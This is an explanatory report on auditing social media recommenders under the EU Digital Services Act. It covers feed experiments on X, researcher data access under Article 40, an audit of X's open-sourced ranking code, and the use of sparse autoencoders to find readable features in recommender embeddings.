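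*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared X's algorithmic "For You" feed with its chronological feed. Users could choose between the two in 2023, and the researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks. At the start, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off.

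Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's opinions to the right. Among roughly 1,200 people who began on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. These figures count everyone by the feed they were assigned, but about 15% said they had not mostly kept to it, so the effect on people who mostly did was probably somewhat larger.

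Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. An earlier experiment with Meta had switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram and found no political effects, which reassured some people. The X result suggests that this reassurance was unwarranted, because switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects. The same problem could affect the before-and-after comparisons that Article 14 of the audit regulation requires. A platform could remove the harmful part of its ranker, see no improvement among existing users, and wrongly conclude that the part had done no harm.

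Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility between parties, but Piccardi and colleagues found one. The results don't necessarily conflict, because one experiment altered a single type of post while the other replaced the entire feed, which changes many things at once.

A weakness of both experiments is that volunteers lost interest. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative ways of ranking content on Facebook, X and Reddit, again through a browser extension. Of the 17,095 people who installed it between July and September 2024, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 5,294 still had it on 10 January 2025. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer, which probably excluded most teenagers.

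Experimental results also take a long time to be published. *Nature* published the 2023 results in February 2026, a month after X had released a rewritten feed. They are sound evidence about a recommender that X no longer runs in that form, but they don't show whether its successor has the same effect.

### What researchers may request under Article 40

Platforms hold records, including what each user saw, that would remove many of these difficulties. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to ask for data.

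Article 40(12) covers data that is already public, such as posts and their like counts. ANCOM's *Researchers’ access to data, pursuant to Article 40*, a guide from the Romanian regulator, explains that both academics and researchers at non-profit bodies may use this data if they study systemic risks in the EU. They apply directly to the platform. According to conference notes from March 2026 on Snurblog, X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Public data can show that a dieting video is popular, but not who saw it.

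For non-public data, researchers need Article 40(4) and must first become vetted researchers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The researchers apply through an online portal. They must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and need what they ask for. They must disclose their funding and promise to publish their results free of charge.
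2. The regulator in the platform's home country, usually Ireland, has 80 working days to decide, and may take longer if it gives reasons.
3. If it agrees, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that fixes the data, the dates and the manner of access.
4. The platform may ask for changes on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would endanger security or confidential information. If it disagrees with the regulator's answer it can propose mediation, which the regulator may decline.

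The regulator can order the platform to transfer the data or to let researchers analyse it in a secure environment that records what they do. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers may request data the catalogues don't list.

A team seeking TikTok data applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. According to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven criteria, including proof of independence and of data security. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience probably doesn't fully explain the rejection.

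*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference on 16 September that regulators had still approved no applications. Nearly eleven months after the portal opened, Article 40(4) had therefore produced no evidence that an auditor could use. Weller also described the platforms' data catalogues as highly superficial.

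### Embeddings, experiment records and models

Recital 13 of the delegated regulation lists examples of data that researchers can request. They include individual users' exposure histories, which would largely solve the problem of self-selected donors. The list also comes close to the inside of the recommender:

| Material | Relevant wording | Could a researcher request it? |
|---|---|---|
| Records of platform experiments | Results of A/B tests on new features | Yes |
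| User and item embeddings | "Data used to personalise recommendations" | Probably |
| The trained model | Neither named nor excluded | Arguable |
| Activations | Neither named nor excluded | Doubtful, unless the platform stores them |

An A/B test shows two random groups of users different versions of a feature. The case for embeddings is strong because a user's embedding is itself data that the system uses to personalise recommendations. It is also personal data, so the researchers would need a legal basis for processing it.

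The case for including models depends on what "data" means, and neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines the term. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this gap by treating "data" as aggregated, anonymised, ready-made datasets. A trained model would fall well outside that reading. The recital supports a broader one, because it describes its list as "current examples" that are expected to change. Bekavac and Mayer make a similar point about source code, which Article 40(4) neither mentions nor excludes.

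Two other provisions would help a researcher who obtained embeddings. Platforms should not restrict researchers' analytical tools, and the operator of a secure environment must supply enough computing power for the project. A vetted researcher could therefore train a probe to test whether users' embeddings reveal age or distress, without receiving the model. This is probably the most realistic legal way for an outsider to study part of a recommender's internals, although nobody is known to have used it.

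### The argument over access

Before Article 40(4) came into use, researchers were already debating how much an auditor needs to see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that outputs alone are not enough to audit AI systems in general. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they miss rare failures. An auditor who sees only outputs can't examine the model separately from the filters around it. The results also depend on which tests the auditor thinks of, and a company that knows the tests can correct its system's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying fault.

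"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters. This is much like the test environment already envisaged in the DSA's audit rules.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, reached a more cautious conclusion. They held that every auditor should have at least output access. In their view, outputs certainly come from the system being audited, whereas other evidence is less conclusive. They added that output tests reveal no trade secrets, cost less, and still work after the company replaces its model. They accepted that such tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that auditors often need further information. But they thought full access was often unnecessary, because an audit method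 meant for many systems can't be tailored to each one.

They proposed treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor presumes that the platform complies and asks how unlikely the evidence would be if it did. Suppose that self-harm videos make up an average of 6% of the feeds of 40 test accounts showing signs of distress and 4% of the feeds of 40 ordinary accounts, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points in each group. The standard error of the difference is √(4²/40 + 4²/40), or about 0.89 points, so the 2-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. An auditor who tolerates a 5% risk of a false accusation would reject the presumption of compliance, but one who tolerates only 1% would not. Statistics alone can't determine the right threshold, and Cen and Alur compare the choice to the burden of proof in law.

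Both papers accept that outputs are sometimes insufficient, but they differ over how much access to grant by default. Cen and Alur's objection about scale is weaker than usual for the DSA, because each audit already concerns a single very large platform. The minimum access that Cen and Alur recommend is also demanding, because auditors must be able to put queries of their choice to the system. Nobody outside TikTok can submit a user's history and receive a ranked list in return, and test accounts have to build up that history one video at a time. Most outside audits of feeds therefore fall short even of that minimum.

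*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) proposes that DSA auditors draw a sample of content for each risk and have people assess it against the law. The paper distinguishes samples taken before moderation, which show what users upload, from samples taken afterwards, which show what others can still see. The method requires platform data but no access to the ranker. It suits illegal content better than harm that builds up through repeated exposure to videos that may each be lawful.

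Bekavac and Mayer, writing in November 2026, agree with Casper and colleagues that auditors need to look inside these systems, but they note that outsiders cannot confirm that a platform runs the code it discloses. This is a version of Cen and Alur's worry about attribution, and it applies to disclosed models too. An auditor with output access could partly address it by giving the disclosed model the same histories as a set of test accounts and comparing its rankings with the feeds those accounts received. A close match would not prove that the model was genuine, since later filters also shape the feed, but a large unexplained mismatch would be a good reason to distrust any finding from inside the model.

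## What source code reveals: the case of X

Reading a platform's source code can show auditors rules that they would otherwise have to guess from the feed. X is the natural platform to examine this way because it is the only major social network to have opened parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Bekavac and Mayer's audit, published in November 2026, is the most systematic reading of that code.

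### Two repositories

X keeps its code in two separate public repositories, and a finding about one may be false of the other.

| | Older repository | Newer repository |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | March 2023, with updates in July 2023 and September 2025 | January 2026, with large updates in May and August and smaller ones since |
| Ranking model | Navi by default; an early version of Phoenix, switched off | Phoenix |
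| Ranking weights | Absent from the 2025 version | Published in August 2026 |
| Trained production model | Withheld | Withheld |

Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, promised in March 2023 that the first release of its code would let anyone work out fairly accurately what users would probably see. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the release "highly redacted, incomplete", but found no sign that the code was fake. Twitter left out the trained models and suggested that people train their own on simulated data. The Knight First Amendment Institute thought that doing so would be a good exercise for engineers but of limited value to anyone studying how information spreads. Twitter also withheld the training code for most of the classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts, because it feared people would use the code to evade them.

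The Knight Institute considered the scoring formula the most important thing Twitter revealed. Bekavac and Mayer recount that Messing found the formula's weights in a companion repository. A reply was worth 27 likes, or 150 if the post's author engaged with it.

### Walking backwards from the timeline

Bekavac and Mayer audited the older repository as it stood after the September 2025 update. It contains about 615,000 lines of code, mostly in the languages Scala and Java, spread over dozens of services. Nobody could sensibly read that from beginning to end, so they started from the timeline that users see and followed each decision back to whatever produced it. They call this a "backwards walk", and it has five steps:

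1. List the components that X publicly describes as live or recently changed, such as the labels that the language model Grok attaches to posts.
2. Start in the code that assembles the timeline and follow its connections to each of those components.
3. Check that the code X registers for the live feed can reach the component. Set aside anything that nothing calls.
4. Trace every signal the component uses until its source turns up in the repository or the trail leads out of it.
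5. Grade how much of the component an auditor can inspect, and record each missing piece that live code depends on as a "dead end".

X released the 2025 update in one batch that added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195, so comparing it with the previous version showed where the Grok components were. Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and trace references, then verified each claim about the code themselves.

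The reachability check in the third step kept the audit from mistaking old code for part of the current feed. X had rebuilt the "For You" feed around a single pipeline but left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. Those old files refer to 36 parameters, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and the 17 engagement weights of the old ranker. X defined all 36, with default values, in July 2023, but the current code doesn't define them, so they look like settings X is hiding. An auditor who skipped the check might have accused X of secretly filtering out its competitors, based on code that the released feed never runs.

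### Four tiers of inspectability

Bekavac and Mayer sort components into four classes:

- Class I, fully inspectable. The repository contains both the logic and the numbers. One example is the formula for an account's reputation score, which starts from PageRank, a measure of how central the account is in the network of follows. The code computes 130 + 5.21 × ln(PageRank), rounds the result and keeps it between 0 and 100. An account with a PageRank of one in a million would score 58, before a penalty for following many more people than follow it back.
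- Class II, parameter-dependent. The auditor can read the logic, but X sets the numbers elsewhere. By default, a post from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 75% of its score, and X can override that figure without touching the public code.
- Class III, interface only. The auditor can see the code call an outside service or model, and what comes back, but not how the service arrives at it. The component that attaches Grok's labels to posts works this way.
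- Class IV, opaque. The repository contains only a name. The code reads a list of "evergreen" posts from an internal table, for instance, but contains nothing about how posts get onto the list.

Bekavac and Mayer show how the classes combine by following one post, a reply by a paying, "Blue-verified" user, as it is scored for someone who does not follow that user. The feed draws on about 35 sources to find such posts, and X's settings determine which of them run (Class II). A fixed rule drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old (Class I). Navi, which runs as an outside service, predicts 15 kinds of engagement (Class III), and weights from outside the code combine the predictions into a score (Class II). The default settings then multiply the score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving 56.25% of the original score.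 The auditor can follow the reply through every stage but cannot tell whether it would reach the top of the feed.

### The 13 dead ends

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where live code depends on something X did not release.

| Missing from the release | Class | What access would show |
|---|---|---|
| Navi, with its input features and learned weights | III | How it scores posts, and how much verification and Grok's labels count |
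| The early Phoenix model and the definitions of its engagement types | III | Whether and how it ranks posts |
| The services that compute how well a post matches a user's interests | III | How shared interests affect ranking |
| Settings and data behind the reputation scores | II | How reputation affects ranking |
| Grok's labelling prompts and model | III | How Grok produces its labels |
| Definitions of Grok's labels | IV | The full set of labels, including political ones |
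| Identifiers of Grok's topics | III | Which topic each score refers to |
| The source of the evergreen list | IV | What makes a post "evergreen" |
| The process that fills the evergreen video index | III | Which videos the feed can retrieve whatever their age |
| The source of the gold, grey and legacy verification marks | IV | How X assigns them |
| The product behind the video carousel in the feed | IV | How X selects, filters and ranks those videos |
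| Production values of 30 ranking weights | II | Which behaviour the system rewards |
| On/off settings for Grok's labels, Phoenix, evergreen channels and logging | II | Which components run at all |

Ten of the 13 fall into the two least inspectable classes. X could fill the last two gaps in the table by publishing a list of numbers and switches. In the 2025 code, all 30 ranking weights default to zero, so a reader can see which actions the system predicts but not which of them raise a post's ranking.

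The evergreen list shows how a dead end can hide a policy. Posts on the list gain extra routes into people's feeds, including some across national borders. These routes are off by default in the code, and nobody outside X can tell whether they are on in production. If they are, X has an editorial channel with unknown criteria. Bekavac and Mayer think such a channel would plausibly count among the "main parameters" that Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to publish.

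The gaps around Grok are harder to fill. When its labels are switched on, 13 of them are attached to each post, and four filters, the ranking model and a later score adjustment can use them. The release does not define "slop" or "low quality", because Grok makes those judgements internally and the code only receives the results. A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer cite the example of Meta's AI agent Muse, which treats certain web addresses, including those of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press, as part of a "safety blocklist".

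### What an audit would need

Bekavac and Mayer treat their table as a list of requests that regulators or vetted researchers could make. They ask for four things in general:

- The prompts, training objectives and accuracy of each language-model component, label by label.
- The production values of all settings, including those that differ between groups of users in an experiment.
- A list of the pipelines that actually run, with dead code removed or marked.
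- Public releases that keep pace with the live system, so that auditors can date their findings.

The last request addresses the gap between promised and actual updates. Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the older repository has had two substantial updates in more than three years.

Even with the prompts and the model, an auditor might not be able to reproduce Grok's decisions. X labels each post once and stores the result, and a second run on the same post may produce a different label. The auditor would therefore need the stored labels too. This complicates internal inspection, because studying how Grok processes a post today may not explain the label that kept the post out of people's feeds last month.

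Bekavac and Mayer could not observe in their audit which code paths run in production, how often a rule applies or what effect it has on anyone's feed. They see code review as a complement to output-based audits. Researchers using test accounts have found, for example, that new accounts on X received right-leaning feeds during the 2024 US election. Code review can help show whether such a skew could come from the choice of candidate posts, the ranking weights or paid verification. The answer could also affect who is liable, because the DSA's exemption for hosting services protects a platform from liability for what its users post, whereas Articles 34 and 35 make it responsible for risks from its own design.

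### The newer repository and the small Phoenix model

Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the newer repository, partly because X's help pages still refer to the older one. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Musk promised on 10 January 2026 to publish the new code within seven days and to do so again every four weeks. X published it on 20 January, and the next large update came in May.

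Researchers criticised the January release. In *Phoenix*, X described the model code as "example code". Gregor Wiedemann argued in an expert comment for Leibniz-HBI that the new version was less transparent than it looked. Earlier versions had openly revealed preferences for Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. A transformer now selects the posts, and if it has learned a similar preference, that preference will not be visible in the code.

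In May, X released a small, pretrained version of Phoenix that outsiders could run, with a program that performs retrieval and ranking in the same order as the live system. The model has two transformer layers, four attention heads (the parts that let it relate one item in a user's history to another) and embeddings of 256 numbers, in a file of about 3 gigabytes. By the usual rule of thumb, a transformer layer needs about 12 × 256² parameters, so two layers need roughly 1.6 million, or a few megabytes. Almost all of the file is therefore presumably embedding tables, and anyone trying to understand this model would probably spend more time on them than on the network.

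A researcher could use the small model to practise the methods of internal inspection, learn where Phoenix stores its activations and write tools that an auditor might later run at X. But any findings would be about the small model, and a large model trained on far more behaviour may learn concepts that a two-layer one cannot. The EU's audit rules also treat a test environment that does not faithfully represent the real system as a misstatement by the platform.

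The August release made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes TechCrunch. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said that people could now run the ranker outside the company. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, adds that X wants outsiders to audit the code and that some unnamed academics saw it in advance. According to Antipov, the release contains the code X uses to train and serve Phoenix in production, along with synthetic data and reduced configurations for experiments. An auditor can therefore train their own Phoenix, but it would learn the habits of invented users rather than those of the real teenagers a risk assessment is about.

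*What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August code, lists what X still withholds, including the trained weights of Phoenix (the ranking model), the prompts for Grox (the system that classifies posts), the advertising auction and the way X builds a user's action history. X also replaced several severity cutoffs, which decide how bad a post must be before a rule applies, with the dummy value 9.99. The ranking weights, which were missing from the older repository, are now public.

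On 15 July Musk promised to open X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) ("Musk: X goes fully open source"). Such a check would answer the objection that outsiders cannot tell whether X runs the code it publishes. X has also begun to let some users download monthly totals of the labels on their accounts and posts, which gives outsiders a limited way to test whether X uses the published labels.

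### Two posts that change places

The ranking weights matter because changing them can reorder a feed without any change to the model. The following example uses invented predicted probabilities but the actual ratios of the reply weight to the like weight, which were 27 to 1 in 2023 and 10 to 1 in August 2026. The like weight is set at 0.5 in both cases.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
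| Predicted chance of a reply | 1% | 2% |
| Score with 2023 weights (like 0.5, reply 13.5) | 0.100 + 0.135 = 0.235 | 0.025 + 0.270 = 0.295 |
| Score with August 2026 weights (like 0.5, reply 5) | 0.100 + 0.050 = 0.150 | 0.025 + 0.100 = 0.125 |

Post B ranks first under the 2023 weights, and post A ranks first under the 2026 weights. A has a 15-point advantage in likes and B has a 1-point advantage in replies, so B ranks first whenever a reply counts more than 15 times as much as a like. The example holds the predictions fixed to isolate the effect of the weights, but the two systems used different models and would have made different predictions.

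Suppose B is the kind of post that starts arguments. An auditor who recorded every activation in the model would get identical results in both years. The auditor could describe in detail how the model predicts that people will reply to B, but would not find the decision to rank such posts first, because someone at the company made it by choosing one number outside the network.

A reviewer could just as easily make the opposite mistake and miss a change in the ranking. Suppose X keeps the 2026 weights but retrains the model on newer data, and the model now predicts a 3% chance of a reply to B. B's score rises to 0.025 + 0.150 = 0.175, and B overtakes A. A reviewer comparing the two versions of the code would find no difference.

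Only the ratios between weights affect the order, since doubling every weight doubles every score. This makes individual changes easy to misread. For example, the penalty for "not interested" grew at every step that Mick recorded between August and early December. But the weight on a like grew by a larger proportion, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes in August to about 79 in December.

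Rules around the formula can matter more than the weights. Mick reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies and that, according to X, the ranking ignores predicted replies to posts with this label. If post B had the label, its score under the August weights would fall from 0.125 to 0.025. The public code does not include the last switch that would activate the rule. Mick guesses that it is on, because the system looks up the labels of 200 posts each time it builds a feed, and X would have little reason to have it do so if the rule were off. This is a sensible guess, but an auditor would have to ask X for the switch's value.

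### Where the code runs out

The history of paid verification shows how a policy can move from code into a model. In the March 2023 code, a post by a Blue-verified author had its score multiplied by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for those who did not, so anyone reading the code could see how the badge affected an author's reach. Bekavac and Mayer found that by the 2025 code these boosts had been removed or remained only in code that no longer ran. Verification is now an input to Navi, which may have learned to favour verified authors, rank them lower or ignore their status. The European Commission's 2025 decision against X over the checkmark concerned its deceptive design and did not settle how it affects ranking.

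To find out, Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X to score matched posts twice, once with the verification input on and once with it off. The test requires the trained model, but X's engineers could run it and hand over the scores without anyone looking inside the network. When the concern is about a specific input, such a test takes less work than internal inspection and is easier to interpret.

Grok can label a post as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is used only for measurement and does not affect recommendations. The backwards walk supports this, because no filter, score adjustment or model input in the release uses the label. On that narrow point, the code is better evidence than any number of test accounts, but it can't rule out uses outside the release. If X turns on a logging setting, the system records how many left, right and neutral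 posts it showed to each identified viewer, and services X has not released could read those records.

The ranker may respond to politics even without a political input. Phoenix learns from what people liked, replied to and shared, and those histories may reveal a person's politics quite well. Similarly, a model can respond to distress without the platform listing it as an input. The auditor then has no separate input to disable. Scoring invented histories would involve the same guesswork as using test accounts, so the auditor would need to find the pattern in the model's embeddings and activations.

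## Feature dictionaries: finding readable concepts inside a recommender

A feature dictionary lets an auditor search a recommender's embeddings or activations without deciding beforehand what to look for. It breaks each of these lists of numbers into a few "features". A person or a language model then works out what each feature stands for by looking at the items or users that activate it most. Several research teams have built these dictionaries for recommenders since 2024, nearly always with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few parts. They have found features that respond to horror films, K-pop, gluten-free baking mixes and people who buy premium dog food. No regulator or auditor is known to have used the method on a platform's live recommender, so the evidence comes from experiments on public data about films, music, shopping and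 restaurants.

### Why embeddings are hard to read

Recommenders aren't trained to make the individual numbers in their embeddings readable. A two-tower model's score depends only on the dot product of the user and item embeddings. In the earlier example, a user at (0.6, 0.8) and a post at (0.8, 0.6) had a score of 0.96. If every user and item were rotated by 90 degrees, this pair would move to (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the score would still be 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The rotation would change the individual numbers without changing any recommendations. An auditor therefore can't expect the seventeenth number in an embedding to mean anything by itself. Any readable structure is more likely to lie in directions that combine many of the numbers.

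There are also more concepts than dimensions. A 64-dimensional space can have at most 64 directions at right angles to one another, but a film catalogue has far more than 64 themes. Researchers who study language models suspect that each concept has its own direction in a network and that these directions overlap, which causes little interference if only a few concepts are present at once. They call this "superposition".

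A team at Amazon, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, argue that the same thing happens to users. Suppose a shopper's embedding is the average of the embeddings of everything they bought, and that 70% of their purchases are typical of dog lovers and 30% of new parents. The shopper's embedding will then be roughly 0.7 times the average dog-lover purchase plus 0.3 times the average new-parent purchase. In general:

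u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K

Here d_k is the average embedding of items typical of behaviour type k, and w_k is the share of the user's behaviour that belongs to that type. Most shares are zero. The formula follows from arithmetic when the user's embedding is a plain average. For a transformer it holds only approximately, and Kozaczuk and colleagues offer it as a plausible assumption to test. The directions d_k also overlap, since a "coffee connoisseur" and a "home barista" buy much the same things. To interpret users' embeddings, an analyst has to recover both the directions and the shares from those embeddings alone.

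### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to do this by learning to copy. Its encoder turns an embedding or a set of activations, x, into a much longer list z with one number per feature, most of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature, and these columns together are the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to make the following loss as small as possible:

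loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

A tiny example shows what the penalty does. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the dictionary has three features: "horror" at (1, 0), "comedy" at (0, 1) and "horror comedy" at (0.6, 0.8). A user sits at (0.9, 1.2). The decoder can rebuild this exactly in two ways:

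| Description of the user | Rebuilt embedding | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 × horror + 1.2 × comedy | (0.9, 1.2) | 2.1 |
| 1.5 × horror comedy | (0.9, 1.2) | 1.5 |

The error is zero either way, so the penalty favours the second description, which uses one feature instead of two. An analyst usually wants the simpler description too. But the user may watch slasher films and sitcoms without ever having seen a horror comedy. The SAE would still label them a horror-comedy fan, and the embedding contains nothing that would reveal the mistake.

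Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. With k = 1, the encoder in this example could take the dot product of the embedding with each direction, which gives 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, and keep only the 1.5. *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this design in a system called RecSAE, which keeps 8 of 1,024 features for each user.

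Recommenders raise a difficulty that language models don't, because a copy can be close to the original and still recommend the wrong things. Suppose the SAE rebuilds the post at (0.8, 0.6) with an error of length 0.1. If the error is (0.06, 0.08), the post's score for the user at (0.6, 0.8) changes by 0.1. If it is (0.08, −0.06), the score doesn't change at all. The ordinary loss treats these errors as equally bad. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, therefore add a term that compares the recommender's predictions before and after reconstruction:

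prediction loss = average over sampled user–item pairs of (original score − score from rebuilt embeddings)²

The recommender stays frozen while the SAE trains. Without the new term, the rebuilt embeddings reproduced the original top-30 lists poorly. Raising the term's weight made the lists more faithful up to a point, but eventually more features became active at once and were harder to interpret. The features were most coherent at an intermediate weight. An analyst therefore has to choose between a dictionary that is easy to read and one that is faithful to the model, and an audit report would need to justify the choice.

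### What the features respond to

*Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful comparison with human categories. The researchers trained small transformers, with three layers and 64 activations at each step, to predict the next film or song a person would choose. The films came from MovieLens-20M, a public set of film ratings, and the songs from a similar collection called Music4All. The training data included only which items each person had chosen and in what order, with no titles or genres. The researchers then trained an SAE with 2,048 features on activations from a separate group of users.

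For each film genre, they looked for the feature whose activation correlated best with that genre. A correlation of 1 would mean the feature tracked the genre perfectly, and 0 would mean it did not track the genre at all.

| Genre | Correlation of the best feature | Share of the genre's cases that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Horror | 0.71 | 89% |
| Science fiction | 0.64 | 87% |
| Comedy | 0.44 | 55% |
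| Drama | 0.32 | 37% |
| Crime | 0.29 | 34% |

Across all 19 genres, the best dictionary features averaged 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best single activations in the original layer, so the dictionary was clearly easier to read than the raw activations. But for pop, the most common music genre, one of the original activations tracked the genre better than any feature did, because each feature captured only part of it.

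Many features matched no official genre. One responded to Japanese anime but hardly to other animation, another to non-English films, and a third to films from the 1980s. One covered the *Star Wars* series, while others responded to only a single *Star Wars* film.

Arviv and colleagues worked with two simpler recommenders and much smaller dictionaries, with 22 features for films and 70 for music. They measured each feature's "purity", the share of its most activating items that carry the matching tag. With matrix factorisation, a basic method that scores items by dot product, all the top 50 films for the horror, comedy and science-fiction features had the matching tag. They found no feature for action or adventure in their other recommender, a small neural network.

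Horror did well in both studies, while crime did badly. In the purity test, only about half of the top 50 films for the crime features were tagged as crime. Klenitskiy and colleagues suggest that broad, loosely defined genres do poorly because they turn up in too many different contexts. The audience plausibly matters most, since these models learn only from who watches what, and a genre with devoted fans produces a clearer pattern in the data than one that everybody watches now and then.

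In the same dictionaries, Arviv and colleagues found a feature for each recommender that responded to a film's popularity rather than its content. The 50 films that activated it most in the neural recommender ranked, on average, within the most popular 4% of the catalogue. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) also uses an SAE to find popularity-related features, in order to adjust them. Such findings could directly help an auditor, since a recommender that favours items that are already popular may help a harmful trend to spread.

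A variant called the Matryoshka SAE is designed to order features from general to specific. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, trained one with 50 features on embeddings of Amazon fashion products. The SAE had to reconstruct each embedding from the first 5 features alone, then from the first 10, and so on up to all 50, and the loss summed the errors at every stage. Most of the first 22 features got labels as broad as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", and more specific features came later. Six of the 50 responded mainly to women's clothing and shoes, although neither the recommender nor the SAE was given product categories. Those six would matter to an auditor checking for discrimination. Arviv and colleagues found that the variant made little difference on films, but on music it put features for mainstream electronic listeners early and features for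 fans of Nordic melodic death metal late.

### Labels written by a language model

Klenitskiy and colleagues could check their features against genre tags that already existed. Most of the other teams asked a language model to name the features. RecSAE does it in three steps:

1. It takes the ten cases that activate a feature most and gives five of them to Llama 3 8B, a small language model, which writes one sentence on what they have in common.
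2. It gives the sentence back to the language model with the other five cases and five random cases that did not activate the feature, and asks it to predict the activation in each.
3. It scores the label by the share of the ten predictions that were right.

Wang and colleagues count a label as verified if it scores at least 0.8. In their tests of four recommenders on four datasets, between 9% and 23% of the distinct labels passed, depending on the combination. They point out that most labels on the grocery data scored above 0.6. But half of the test cases are inactive, so a language model that always predicted "inactive" would score 0.5, only one correct answer short of 0.6.

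Three human experts then rated the relevance of 100 labels, all from the minority that had already passed, and gave them an average of 3.89 out of 4. Because of this selection, the high average is weaker evidence that the labels overall are relevant.

Even a plausible label may describe the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues list a feature labeled as fine restaurants with French-inspired food and a focus on wine. The three businesses shown beside it are a restaurant, a French wine bar and a beer garden, all in Philadelphia. Another feature is labeled as Southern comfort food, and its three examples, one of them Mexican, are all in Nashville. The features may well respond to the city, which is an obvious thing for a recommender of local businesses to learn, but an auditor who read only the labels would miss this possibility.

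Random comparison cases also make the test easy to pass. A label such as "videos about self-harm" would do well against random clips of cats and football even if the feature actually responded to recovery diaries. To catch that error, the auditor would have to add hand-picked videos that nearly fit the label but don't.

Kozaczuk and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 name their features and rate its confidence in each name, then dropped any feature rated below 0.6. On film data, this removed about a third of the features. When they gave the same job on shopping data to Llama 3.3 70B, the names were similar, but Llama rated nearly all of them at about 0.92, so the filter removed nothing. The confidence score evidently depends a good deal on which model gives it.

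They also found features that tracked only how many films a person had watched. A language model labelling such a feature is shown the heaviest viewers and will readily find some taste they share. The researchers caught these features by comparing the viewers who activated them with equally heavy viewers who did not, and relabelled any feature for which the two groups' tastes did not differ. An auditor looking for signs of distress would need this check, because a feature that seems to detect distressed teenagers might only detect teenagers who are online for six hours a day.

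### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a real recommender, so nobody can count how many of them the dictionary has found. To avoid this problem, Kozaczuk and colleagues defined 75 types of shopper, such as "drone pilot", "tea lover" and "new parent", and created 100,000 imaginary people, each combining two to six types. A language model wrote a purchase history for each person, with 5% to 20% unrelated purchases mixed in. They then trained a transformer recommender on the histories, took a 256-number embedding for each shopper, and trained an SAE with 300 features on the embeddings.

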